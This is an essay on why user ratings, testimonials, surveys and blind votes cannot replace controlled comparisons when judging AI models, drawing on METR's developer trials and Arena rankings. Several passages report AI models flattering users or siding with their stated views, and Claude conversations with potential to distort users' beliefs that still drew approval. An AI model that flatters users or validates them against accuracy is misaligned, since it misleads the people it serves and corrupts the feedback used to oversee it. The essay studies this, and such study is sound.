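# Can User Preference Ratings Replace Controlled Comparisons in Judging AI Models?

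## What ratings, votes and experiments each measure

People judge AI models, especially the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, partly by what users think of them. App stores collect star ratings, chat windows have thumbs-up buttons, companies publish testimonials, and public websites rank models by users' votes. Researchers also run experiments that measure the results people get when they work with different models. Opinions are easier to collect, because an experiment needs recruits, a task and a way of scoring the results. That makes it tempting to use opinions in place of experiments, both when a buyer picks a model and when a developer decides what to train the next one to do.

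Suppose a software firm is choosing between two coding assistants, A and B. In a staff survey, A gets 4.5 stars out of five and B gets 3.9. The firm then randomly assigns the assistants to staff and gives everyone the same kind of task. People using B complete 70% of tasks correctly, compared with 60% for people using A. A manager who mainly fears that staff will abandon the tool might pick A, while one who has to ship working software would pick B. Both should first find out who answered the survey, since the ratings may have come only from people who had asked for the assistant they were rating.

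Real studies have found splits of roughly this kind. *The RealHumanEval* (2024) compared seven code-writing models and found that benchmark scores and programmers' preferences sometimes matched the programmers' productivity and sometimes did not. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave a single model several sets of instructions and randomly assigned each participant to one version. After repeated pressure towards a wrong answer, 81.9% of final answers were right for the version instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions. Yet participants rated their satisfaction with the accurate version at 3.76 out of five, and with the ordinary one at 4.41. The match with the imaginary firm is imperfect, because the accuracy figures come from a benchmark and the ratings from conversations about policy. In a separate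 email-writing task, Naveed and Fain found no detectable difference in the quality of the final drafts.

### Design and outcome

Arguments about ratings often confuse how users got a model with what was recorded afterwards. Users may choose a model themselves or receive one at random, which is called random assignment. In either case, the record may contain approval, meaning any favourable judgement a user expresses about a model, or performance, meaning a result measured independently of the user's opinion, such as a correct answer or a finished task. Each way of getting a model can be paired with either kind of record, so there are four combinations.

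| | Approval | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| **Users chose the model** | People who picked assistant A give it 4.5 stars | The firm compares the error rates of staff who picked A with those of staff who picked B |
| **Chance chose the model** | Users vote for the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them | The firm hands out A and B by lot and counts correct tasks |

Blind votes, the method people most often misclassify, are controlled comparisons that measure approval. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known example, the public site now called Arena. A user types any question, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for one of the answers before the site shows the models' names. Because the same person judges both answers to the same question at the same moment, the models differ while all else is equal or balanced by chance,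 which is what makes the comparison controlled. Critics are right that the votes do not record whether an answer was correct, but that is a limit of the outcome measured rather than a flaw in the design.

Replacing controlled comparisons with ratings raises two questions. The first is whether ratings from people who chose their own model can show the model's effect. The second is whether users' approval can substitute for a measure of performance, even in a careful comparison.

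Ordinary benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions with known answers, also fit this scheme, except that they involve no user. Every model answers the same questions, so a benchmark is a controlled comparison with performance as its outcome. A high score shows what the model gets right alone, which may differ from what a person gets right with its help. Chiang and colleagues sort benchmarks in a two-way table. One distinction is whether the questions are fixed or fresh, which concerns where the questions come from but not how anyone came to be using the model. The other is whether the score rests on known answers or on human preference, which is close to the distinction between performance and approval.

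### What it means for a model to cause a result

The standard statistical definition of a causal effect compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, stresses that an effect is always relative to some alternative and on a particular measure. The claim "Assistant A helps programmers" is therefore incomplete without a definition of help and an alternative to compare A with, such as assistant B or no assistant.

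Write Y(A) for the result that a given user would get with model A, and Y(B) for the result that the same user would get with model B on the same occasion. The causal effect of having A rather than B, for that user, is

Y(A) − Y(B).

If Y is 1 for a correct task and 0 for a failed one, the effect is −1 for a programmer who would fail with A and succeed with B. If Y is a star rating instead, the formula gives the model's effect on approval.

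Nobody can observe both terms, which Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. With a light switch, one can get around this by flicking the switch and comparing before with after, assuming the room has not otherwise changed. But a programmer who has done a task with A already knows the task when she tries it with B, so the second attempt is not a fresh trial. Similarly, a user who gives a testimonial reports what happened with A and has to guess what would have happened with B.

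People can be poor at this guess even with some help. In the experiment behind *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), subjects made choices and wrote instructions describing what they wanted. One AI agent worked from the choices, another from the instructions, and the subjects then picked one of the two to decide for them. The better agent varied a good deal from person to person. Subjects mostly picked the agent they thought was better, but they overestimated the gap between the two. They chose the better one at a rate not significantly above the 50% expected from guessing.

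What an experiment can recover is an average over many users:

E[Y(A)] − E[Y(B)].

E is the average over everyone in the group of interest. The first term is the average result if all of them had A, and the second is the average if all of them had B. The advantage of using averages is that we can estimate the two from different people.

This works only if the people who supply each half resemble the whole group. A researcher observes E[Y(A) | got A], the average result with A among those who got A. That can be far from E[Y(A)] if, say, the strongest programmers all got A. A coin flip, however, is unrelated to skill, patience or the difficulty of someone's work. If a coin decides who gets A, those who get it are a random sample of everyone, so their average estimates E[Y(A)]. Likewise, the average of those who get B estimates E[Y(B)]. The difference between the two averages then estimates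 the causal effect, with a chance error that shrinks as the groups grow. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) illustrates this with a hypothetical randomised trial in which the assistants misread their orders and give each treatment to the wrong group. The expected result would be the same, because only chance distinguished the groups.

Two models that tie on average may each be clearly better for many people, because an average can hide opposite effects on individuals. *Causal Inference* describes an imaginary family of 20 in which ten would die with a heart transplant and ten would die without one. The average effect is zero, but the transplant would save six of them and kill six others.

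### What can go wrong

Confounding occurs when groups differ in something other than the model that also affects the result. To see how much this can distort a result, suppose the imaginary firm has 100 programmers, half of them experienced, and lets them choose their own assistant.

| | Correct with A | Correct with B | Number who choose A | Number who choose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 experienced staff | 80% | 90% | 40 | 10 |
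| 50 novices | 40% | 50% | 10 | 40 |

Both groups do 10 points better with B. But most of the people who choose A are experienced, and if each person does one task, the A users get 36 of 50 right (72%) while the B users get 29 of 50 right (58%). Assistant A looks 14 points better when it is 10 points worse. Holland shows that when the effect is the same for everyone, the observed gap equals the true effect plus the gap the groups would have shown *on the same model*. With B, the people who chose A would have scored 82%, 24 points more than the people who chose B. Adding the true effect of −10 gives the observed +14. The comparison is misleading even though the firm counted correct tasks rather than stars.

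An analyst could compare the ratings separately for experienced staff and novices, and would find B ahead in both groups. This works here because experience is the only confounder and the firm has a record of it. In real data, the recorded differences may not be the ones that matter, whereas random assignment also balances unrecorded differences, on average.

Choosing a model may also change how much a user benefits from it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) takes its title from the main finding of experiments in which participants talked in real time with either a person or an AI model. If the finding holds more widely, satisfied customers who picked a model may be reporting a real gain that an employer or a school would not get by giving everyone the same model.

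Selection bias is distortion that arises because the people who use or rate a product, or stay in a study, differ from those who do not. Random assignment does not prevent it once people start dropping out. In an example from *Causal Inference*, an investigator flips a coin to decide whether to look up at the sky as each pedestrian approaches, then keeps data only from pedestrians who consent afterwards. Shy people tend to refuse, and so do people who feel tricked by her looking up. The pedestrians who saw her look up and still consented are therefore unusually bold, and would have been more likely to look up even if she hadn't.

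Ratings can also mislead when unhappy users leave before rating. Suppose 1,000 users are randomly assigned to model A and another 1,000 to model B, and 600 in each group are satisfied. One in ten of A's satisfied users and one in ten of its unhappy users leave a rating, so A gets 60 favourable ratings and 40 unfavourable ones, or 60% favourable. B's users would rate at the same rate, but half of the unhappy users who would have left a rating close the window before the rating button appears. B therefore gets 60 favourable ratings and 20 unfavourable ones, or 75% favourable, even though it satisfied the same number of users as A.

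Blinding means hiding from the judge which model produced an answer, because a user who expects a famous model to be good may rate it higher. Arena hides the names until after the vote, and Chiang and colleagues also filter out conversations in which a model or company name appears. Performance measures can need blinding too. Naveed and Fain used an AI model to grade the emails in their study, and did not tell it which version of the assistant was used or whether a draft came before or after the assistant's feedback. Blinding does not remove the effect of a judge's tastes, such as a preference for confident answers.

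A surrogate is an easily measured quantity used in place of the outcome one cares about. The term comes from medicine. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from two US health agencies, defines a surrogate endpoint as a substitute for directly measuring how a patient "feels, functions, or survives". A surrogate is useful only if it predicts the outcome it replaces. A star rating is a surrogate when the firm reads it as a sign of correct code, and the firm has to test whether it predicts correct code. If the firm only wants to know whether staff like the tool, the rating is itself the outcome and doesn't need this test.

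### What "quality" can mean

"Better model" has at least four meanings in this debate, and the model that is best in one sense may not be best in another. A model can be *pleasing*, meaning that people enjoy using it and want to use it again. It can be *correct*. It can be *useful over time*, which a single session rarely reveals; an assistant that finishes today's task may write code that nobody on the team can maintain in a year. And it can be *good for the user* even if the user doesn't appreciate it at the time, like a friend who talks someone out of a bad investment.

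Even within coding, correctness is different from value to the programmer, because code that fails a test can still save an hour if the mistake is easy to fix. *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (2022) examines how well automatic correctness tests approximate value, using experienced programmers' separate ratings of generated code for perceived accuracy, effort and value.

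If "better" means more pleasing to users, their approval measures it directly, and no test score could improve on that. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group makes a similar distinction in medicine. It notes that symptoms known only to the patient, such as the intensity of pain, can only come from the patient's own report, and it separates these reports from performance outcomes like a timed walk. Similarly, only the user can report whether a chatbot felt respectful or dull. Whether its tax advice was right is closer to the timed walk, and a user's opinion is at best a surrogate for accuracy. A well-run blind vote can therefore settle which of two models people prefer, but not which one gets more right.

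Chiang and colleagues defend ratings by arguing that for many complex tasks a definitive right answer is hard or impossible to establish, that fixed test questions become contaminated over time, and that such questions miss the open-ended way people use chatbots. Votes come from users with their own purposes, while an experiment with a clear score may measure skill at a task no user has. By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had gathered about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people writing in more than 100 languages, and Chiang and colleagues report that these votes agree well with those of expert raters. This agreement supports the use of votes, although experts who judge by preference can share the crowd's tastes.

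One reason to measure performance is that people often consult a model because they do not know the answer. They can judge its tone, fluency and apparent confidence, but they have to take the substance on trust. A count of correct tasks does not depend on the user's ability to spot errors. The subjects who could not tell which agent served them better still had plenty of opinions about it. If the imaginary firm had bought A because of its star ratings, it would have lost ten correct tasks in every hundred without anyone noticing, since no programmer sees the work that B would have helped them do.

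Another reason to be careful with user ratings is that a common way of training models can reward sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user where accuracy or good advice calls for something else. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. Developers use those preferences to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers as people would, and then train the first model to produce answers that score highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to give agreement a higher score. Naveed and Fain cite earlier evidence that human preference data can favour agreeable answers even when these are no more truthful. In their own tests, the model with no special instructions sided with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on one set of two-choice questions,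 where a neutral model would do so about half the time. We can't tell from that figure alone whether preference training was the cause, but it does mean that a model may already be inclined to please the people who then rate it.

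## Testimonials, surveys and product ratings without a control group

Most praise for AI products comes from people who chose the product and never did the same work without it. For example, a programmer writes that an assistant made her faster, or a company reports that nine in ten customers would recommend its chatbot. Such reports have no control group, which would be a similar set of people who used another product or none.

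### What "it made me faster" leaves out

Suppose a programmer says that a coding assistant let her finish a feature in three days instead of five. She observed the three days, but the five is a guess. Her guess may be good if she has built many similar features, but she may also have more practice now, or this feature may have been simpler. People also often try a new tool after a bad month, and the next month is usually closer to normal whether or not they change anything.

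Collecting more testimonials doesn't solve this, because satisfied users are more likely to speak up. Suppose 1,000 programmers adopt an assistant that has no effect on anyone's speed. Output varies from month to month, so perhaps 5% of them would have got a third more done this month anyway. Those 50 people can truthfully write that their output rose by a third after they adopted the assistant. Programmers whose output fell have less reason to write to the company, and the company has little reason to publish their letters. The company could therefore publish ten glowing accounts that are accurate in every detail, even though the assistant made nobody faster.

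A company could survey all its current customers instead of waiting for letters, but current customers are the ones who stayed. If 1,000 people sign up, 800 leave within six months, and 180 of the remaining 200 say the assistant saves them time, the company can advertise a figure of 90%. Those 180 are only 18% of the people who started. The true success rate could be higher than 18%, since the assistant may have saved time for some people who left because of the price, but the survey can't measure this because it excluded everyone who left.

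### How expectations colour a report

Even a user who compares two of her own sessions may judge them by what she expected. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) studied this in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*. Participants rearranged scrambled letters into words. The researchers told them that an AI system would read their heart rate and facial expressions through a webcam and adjust the difficulty of the puzzles to suit them, but no such system existed and the software adjusted nothing.

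In the second of two experiments, each participant did 40 puzzles with the sham AI and 40 without it, in an order that varied between people. The analysis covered 75 participants. Beforehand, they expected to solve about 24 puzzles with the AI and 21 without. They actually solved 61.2% with it and 60.8% without it, a difference easily explained by chance. Doing the puzzles made them less optimistic by about the same amount in both conditions, so they still rated the AI condition more favourably afterwards.

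The first experiment, which compared separate groups, gave a more mixed result. The webcam story did not significantly raise expectations, but a simpler story did. It claimed that the system made puzzles easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. People who heard it also rated their own performance higher afterwards, although they did no better than people who had been promised no help. They could have caught the deception by watching what followed each mistake, but they agreed more strongly than the control group that the puzzles had adapted well. Kosch and colleagues suggest this was confirmation bias, since people may remember an easy puzzle after a mistake but not notice a hard one.

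Users of a chatbot that writes working code get far more evidence about whether it helps than users of a sham puzzle assistant do. The participants who expected the most from the AI also did somewhat better with it, so belief may sometimes improve performance, though a correlation cannot establish that. Still, a description alone changed people's ratings while their average results stayed the same. Drug trials address this problem by giving the comparison group an inert pill, and Kosch and colleagues recommend similar sham conditions for testing software. For comparisons between two language models, hiding their names is usually easier.

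### What US advertising rules require

Regulators had to decide how much weight to give customer testimonials long before chatbots existed. The Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) explain how the main US consumer-protection agency interprets and applies the law against deceptive advertising. The Guides are not law themselves, but advertisers who ignore them risk enforcement action.

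Under the Guides, an advertiser that publishes a customer's claim about a product's performance needs the same support as if it had made the claim itself. Where appropriate, that support includes "competent and reliable scientific evidence", and the Commission states that consumer endorsements do not count as such evidence. An advertiser therefore cannot substantiate a testimonial with other testimonials, however many it has. The support required depends on what the ad conveys, so the Guides do not require a randomised trial for every claim.

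The advertiser also has to consider whether the customer's experience is typical. In one of the Commission's examples, three homeowners say that a heat pump cut their monthly bills by $100, $125 and $150, when fewer than 20% of buyers will save $100 or more. Adding "Results not typical" is not enough, because the Commission tested similar disclaimers and found that they did not adequately reduce the impression that the results were representative. The advertiser should state what buyers generally save and have evidence for that figure.

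In another example, an ad for a weight-loss programme truthfully says that users who stick with it for six months typically lose 35 pounds, but only a fifth of those who start last that long. The Federal Trade Commission considers this disclosure inadequate because a new customer needs to know what happens to everyone who joins. The same objection applies to the imaginary survey of customers who stayed.

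The Guides require less evidence for opinions than for claims about performance. If three people leaving a cinema praise a film on camera, the studio doesn't need evidence that most viewers would agree, because the audience understands that these are three people's tastes. This is close to the distinction between users liking an AI model and the model performing well. A chatbot company could quote a user who finds its product charming without showing that most users do. If it quoted three programmers who said the product halved their coding time, then by the Guides' reasoning it would need evidence that the product can do this and that buyers can generally expect it.

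### METR's trial of early-2025 coding tools

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has directly tested programmers' claims about speed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and help to improve). The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task.

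When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When generative AI was not allowed, they could still use search engines. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and each took two hours on average. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they typically recorded their screens.

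Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, and AI can raise both without anyone getting more done. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the tasks before the coin flip and measuring the time each took. They defined the effect as

S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI not allowed] − 1,

so a negative value means that AI saved time. The table converts each forecast and result into the time needed for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

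| | Change in time with AI allowed | A 100-minute task takes |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The developers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, and their estimate missed the measured result by 39 percentage points. A simple comparison of average times gave a 34% slowdown, but the coin flips had happened to assign slightly harder tasks to the AI condition. To get the measured result, Becker and colleagues adjusted for this difference using forecasts that developers had made before the flips.

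The measured times came from the developers' own logs, so the trial does not suggest that people can't report anything accurately about their work. Their forecasts were also informative, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They could tell a long task from a short one, but they misjudged how their time compared with what it would have been under the other condition. A testimonial relies on that same judgement, and these developers had the advantage of dozens of hours of logged work under both conditions.

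The screen recordings may help explain why the work felt faster. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. Some said that working with AI took less effort. Becker and colleagues considered whether the developers were trading speed for ease, but found the evidence unclear. If they were, they had a real reason other than speed to be satisfied with AI.

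The slowdown may not generalise, because the study had only sixteen developers and they knew their code extremely well. Their projects averaged more than a million lines and had strict quality standards. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the developers' familiarity with the code and the size of the projects contributed to the slowdown, and they say that AI might substantially speed up work on new projects or in unfamiliar code. The developers also knew which tasks allowed AI, since nobody can hide a coding assistant from its user.

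The slowdown also reflects the tools of February to June 2025 and is out of date as an estimate for current assistants. But the developers misjudged how the tools affected their own speed, and a better model would not by itself make them better at judging this. The gap between perceived and actual speed could shrink or reverse as tools improve. A developer who now claims to be 20% faster may be right, but neither she nor her employer can tell without a controlled comparison.

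### The follow-up, and the developers who stayed away

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones contributed more than 800 tasks. As before, METR randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI. METR (2026) published the estimates in February and warned that the data gave an unreliable signal.

| | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
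|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point towards a speed-up, although both intervals include zero. METR's main worry was that some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusing easier. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

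Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 10% on five of them and by 60% on the other five, saving 35 of the 100 hours. If she submits only the five tasks on which AI helps little, a perfectly run trial will give an estimate of 10%, which is correct for those tasks but far too low for her job as a whole.

Random assignment also could not prevent developers from leaving tasks unfinished. Some were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the slowest of these tasks, working without AI will look quicker than it is. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any single task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

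METR concludes that AI tools from early 2026 probably speed developers up more than those from early 2025 did, and that its estimates probably understate the benefit. It calls the data only very weak evidence about the size of the change. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, filled in the missing tasks and developers with assumed effects and estimated a speed-up of about 20%. It deliberately used high values to see how much selection could matter, and does not present the result as a best guess.

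The first trial probably had some of this selection too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore be too pessimistic an estimate of AI's effect on the developers' work as a whole. But withheld tasks can't easily explain the gap between the perceived and measured effects, because METR asked developers about the tasks they completed in the study.

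A developer who turns down paid work rather than give up AI shows that she values it, but not necessarily that it makes her much faster. Developers in the first trial also tended to keep using Cursor, even though allowing AI had slowed them down on average.

### Asking people how much AI helps

METR has also tried to improve the survey itself. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Questions about the *value* of the work produced lower medians, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

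Speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a day, and truthfully report a large speed-up. But if the dashboard matters little to her project, and she would never have built it by hand, her research has barely sped up. METR also found that two questions about value did not give roughly equivalent answers, as they were designed to, which suggests that respondents find such comparisons hard to put into numbers.

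Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, although the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other subgroup. They may have corrected for the bias METR had found in the first trial, over-corrected for it, or had different work to do. METR weakly favours the first explanation. It also looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could examine public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains.

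Working three times as fast means spending 67% less time on a task, a far larger effect than either estimate from the follow-up experiment. The two studies are hard to compare because they covered different people, tasks and months. Selection may also have raised the survey's figure and lowered the experiment's, because enthusiasts had more reason to answer a survey about AI, while the experiment lost developers who refused to work without it. I would be surprised if either figure applied to programmers in general.

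METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of salary. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because an AI model estimated the salaries and some respondents named sums above their full pay. For future surveys, it suggests taking away people's access for a month with some probability. This would make people answer more seriously and create the comparison group that a survey lacks.

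### Who clicks the thumb

Product logs can hold far more ratings than any survey, but most users never leave one. On Claude.ai, the website for Anthropic's chatbot Claude, users can give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which also shares the conversation with the company. Anthropic warns that the people who do this may not represent its users. It also expects them to flag conversations that were especially helpful or especially bad, so the ratings probably overrepresent both extremes.

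A little algebra shows how much this can matter. Let p be the share of conversations that satisfy the user, r₁ the chance that a satisfied user clicks, and r₀ the chance that a dissatisfied user does. If people click the thumb that matches their opinion, the expected ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down is

p / (1 − p) × r₁ / r₀.

If both groups click equally often, the last fraction is 1 and the logged ratio equals the true ratio. If 80% of conversations satisfy the user but dissatisfied users are twice as likely to click, the true ratio is four to one, while the logged ratio is two to one, or 67% positive. Collecting more ratings would make the 67% figure more precise but would not correct the bias.

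A company can't work out r₁ and r₀ from the ratings alone. If 2% of conversations get a rating and 80% of those ratings are positive, the company knows that 1.6% of all conversations went well and 0.4% went badly. The share of all conversations that went well could be anywhere from 1.6% to 99.6%. Neither extreme is plausible, but ruling them out requires an assumption about the users who didn't leave a rating. The company can narrow the range by asking a random sample of users for a rating and following up with those who don't reply.

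Comparing two models in the same log removes the bias only if r₁/r₀ is the same for both, which it isn't if one model's unhappy users tend to close the window before rating. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, raise a related possibility about trends in Claude's feedback. As models improve, fewer people may click to complain about basic failures, so other kinds of conversation would make up a larger share of the rated ones even without becoming more common among users.

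### When the better model gets the lower score

Confounding can also come from the requests rather than the users, even if everyone rates honestly. In this invented example, two models each handle 1,000 requests, but model A gets mostly easy ones and model B mostly hard ones.

| | Easy requests | Hard requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 810 of 900 satisfied (90%) | 50 of 100 satisfied (50%) | 860 of 1,000 (86%) |
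| **Model B** | 95 of 100 satisfied (95%) | 540 of 900 satisfied (60%) | 635 of 1,000 (63.5%) |

Model B scores higher than Model A on both easy and hard requests, yet its overall score is 22.5 points lower. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises because each overall score is an average weighted by the model's mix of requests, and B received a harder mix. With A's mix, B would have satisfied 855 users with easy requests and 60 with hard ones, for a score of 91.5%, which is 5.5 points above A's. The harder mix lowers B's score by 28 points, which is more than that lead.

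This could easily happen. Users may save their hardest problems for the model they trust most, or a product may automatically send difficult requests to its strongest model. A company that dropped B because of its score would make its service worse for both easy and difficult requests.

Real requests aren't labelled by difficulty, so an analyst has to judge how hard each one is before comparing the models separately on easy and hard requests. That judgement should depend only on what the user asked. Sorting requests by conversation length, for example, would be a mistake because a poor answer can make a conversation longer.

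### Ratings of potentially disempowering conversations

Sharma and colleagues used Claude's logs to study a harm that users may not notice. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. For example, a chatbot might confirm that a user's partner is manipulative after hearing one side of the story, or write a break-up message that she sends unchanged. Researchers can rarely tell someone's real values from a transcript, so they mostly rated the *potential* for disempowerment.

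The study's main sample contained 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each type of disempowerment. In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some type of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

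The approval results come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types of disempowerment potential, conversations rated moderate or severe had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average for all user-rated conversations.

The pattern changed when the transcript contained signs that the harm had happened. Approval fell below average where users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. The method accounts for part of this drop, because the researchers often identified such cases by expressions of regret. Someone who regretted a message but never came back to say so would not be counted. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, which makes sense because a person who believes a false claim has no reason to mark down the chatbot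 that confirmed it.

The study cannot show that disempowering answers *cause* approval. People who are attached to Claude may hand over more decisions to it and also rate it highly whatever it writes. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subject areas, so differences in topic are unlikely to be the whole explanation, but differences between users could still contribute. The thumbs ratings also applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

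The link matters even without a causal explanation, because a developer who selected conversations with a thumbs-up as examples of good behaviour would get a larger share of potentially disempowering conversations than in the rated sample as a whole. It is less clear whether this carries over into training. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to choose among them. Selecting answers this way did not make disempowering ones much more or less common.

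### What uncontrolled feedback does well

A single report can show that a failure is possible. If a user shares a genuine transcript in which a chatbot confirms a delusion, the developer knows that the chatbot can do this. But the developer needs a control group to find out whether a new version does it less often, or whether users end up worse off than they would have been without the product. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent messages written by Claude to partners and relatives and then told Claude that the words did not feel like their own, which a test with fixed questions and correct answers would have missed.

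Feedback can also reveal needs that a product team didn't think to ask about. Among conversations showing moderate or severe reliance on Claude, about a quarter involved people whose other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected. An average satisfaction score would hide these people, who may need something different from a more agreeable chatbot. Surveys are useful for finding such needs because they are cheap and can cover many kinds of work. METR also values them for open-ended questions that would be hard to study any other way.

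Researchers running controlled experiments depend on such reports too. Developers told METR that they were withholding tasks, which the time logs alone would not have revealed. In the first trial, developers said that AI had trouble helping them because they knew the code so well. Becker and colleagues checked this against the measured times and found that the slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew better. They treat that result as suggestive because the trial had only 16 developers, but it is specific enough for the next experiment to test.

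## Blind preference votes between two models

Blind votes avoid two weaknesses of the ratings in a product log. The user doesn't choose which models she gets, and she compares two answers to her own question instead of judging one answer against her expectations. The best-known collection of such votes belongs to Arena, which opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and took its present name in January 2026. The research organisation LMSYS ran the site at first. Arena is now a company and, according to its *FAQ*, supports itself by selling evaluations to businesses and AI developers. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models and about 9.2 million votes in its text chat ranking.

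### One vote, from prompt to reveal

A user might, for example, ask Arena for a polite email declining a wedding invitation. Arena draws two models and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. She can vote at once or ask for changes. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains that the same two models reply to each follow-up. In the version of the site that Chiang and colleagues describe, she has four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The models' names appear after she votes. Users can also choose two named models to compare, but Arena leaves those votes out of its rankings.

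Because the site picks the models, a model's fans can't choose to be shown it, and nobody can save the hardest questions for a favourite. Chiang and colleagues had the site draw pairs more often when their results were still uncertain. In a simulation based on past votes, this cut the votes needed for a given precision in the win rates from 6,800 to 4,400. To keep the uneven draw from distorting the ratings, they gave less weight to votes on pairs that the site had been more likely to draw.

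### How votes become ratings

A model's win rate is a poor guide to its strength because it depends on the opponents. A model that wins half its battles against the best rivals may be better than one that wins 60% against weak ones. Satisfaction scores have a similar problem when one model receives harder requests than another.

Arena deals with it by using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors from paired contests. It gives every AI model a score, s, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

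P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(s_A − s_B)/400)).

If model A leads by 35 points, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−35/400)), which is about 1/1.82, or 55%. If it leads by 100 points, the chance is 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), which is about 1/1.56, or 64%.

| A's lead in points | Expected share of votes for A, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 7 | 51% |
| 35 | 55% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

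Only the differences between scores have meaning. Adding 500 points to every model's score would change none of these percentages, so whether 1,500 is a high score depends on what the other models scored.

A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. If there are only two models and A wins 640 of 1,000 decisive votes, the best-fitting lead is 100 points. With hundreds of models, the method also uses indirect evidence. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A should beat C in 76% of votes, even if no one has voted on A against C. Arena's early rankings used Elo scores, the system used in chess. Chiang and colleagues replaced them with Bradley-Terry scores, because those are better for statistical estimation.

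A model's score has a 95% margin of error of about 22 points either way after 1,000 decisive battles against equally strong opponents of known strength. Narrowing the margin to 7 points would take roughly 9,500 votes. Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before it lists a model.

In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Arena with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. Under Arena's rating formula, voters who saw answers from both would pick the leader's about 51 times in 100. The tenth model had 1,501 points, and the leader would beat it about 54 times in 100. A buyer who rejected the tenth model because of its rank would therefore be acting on a small difference in voter preference.

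### What a lead in votes establishes

In a blind vote, the voter sees both answers before she judges them, so the vote comes close to showing what each model would have done for her on the same occasion. But it doesn't compare the effects of using each answer. If the answers are drafts of an email to her friends, for example, she will send only one and won't find out how they would have taken the other.

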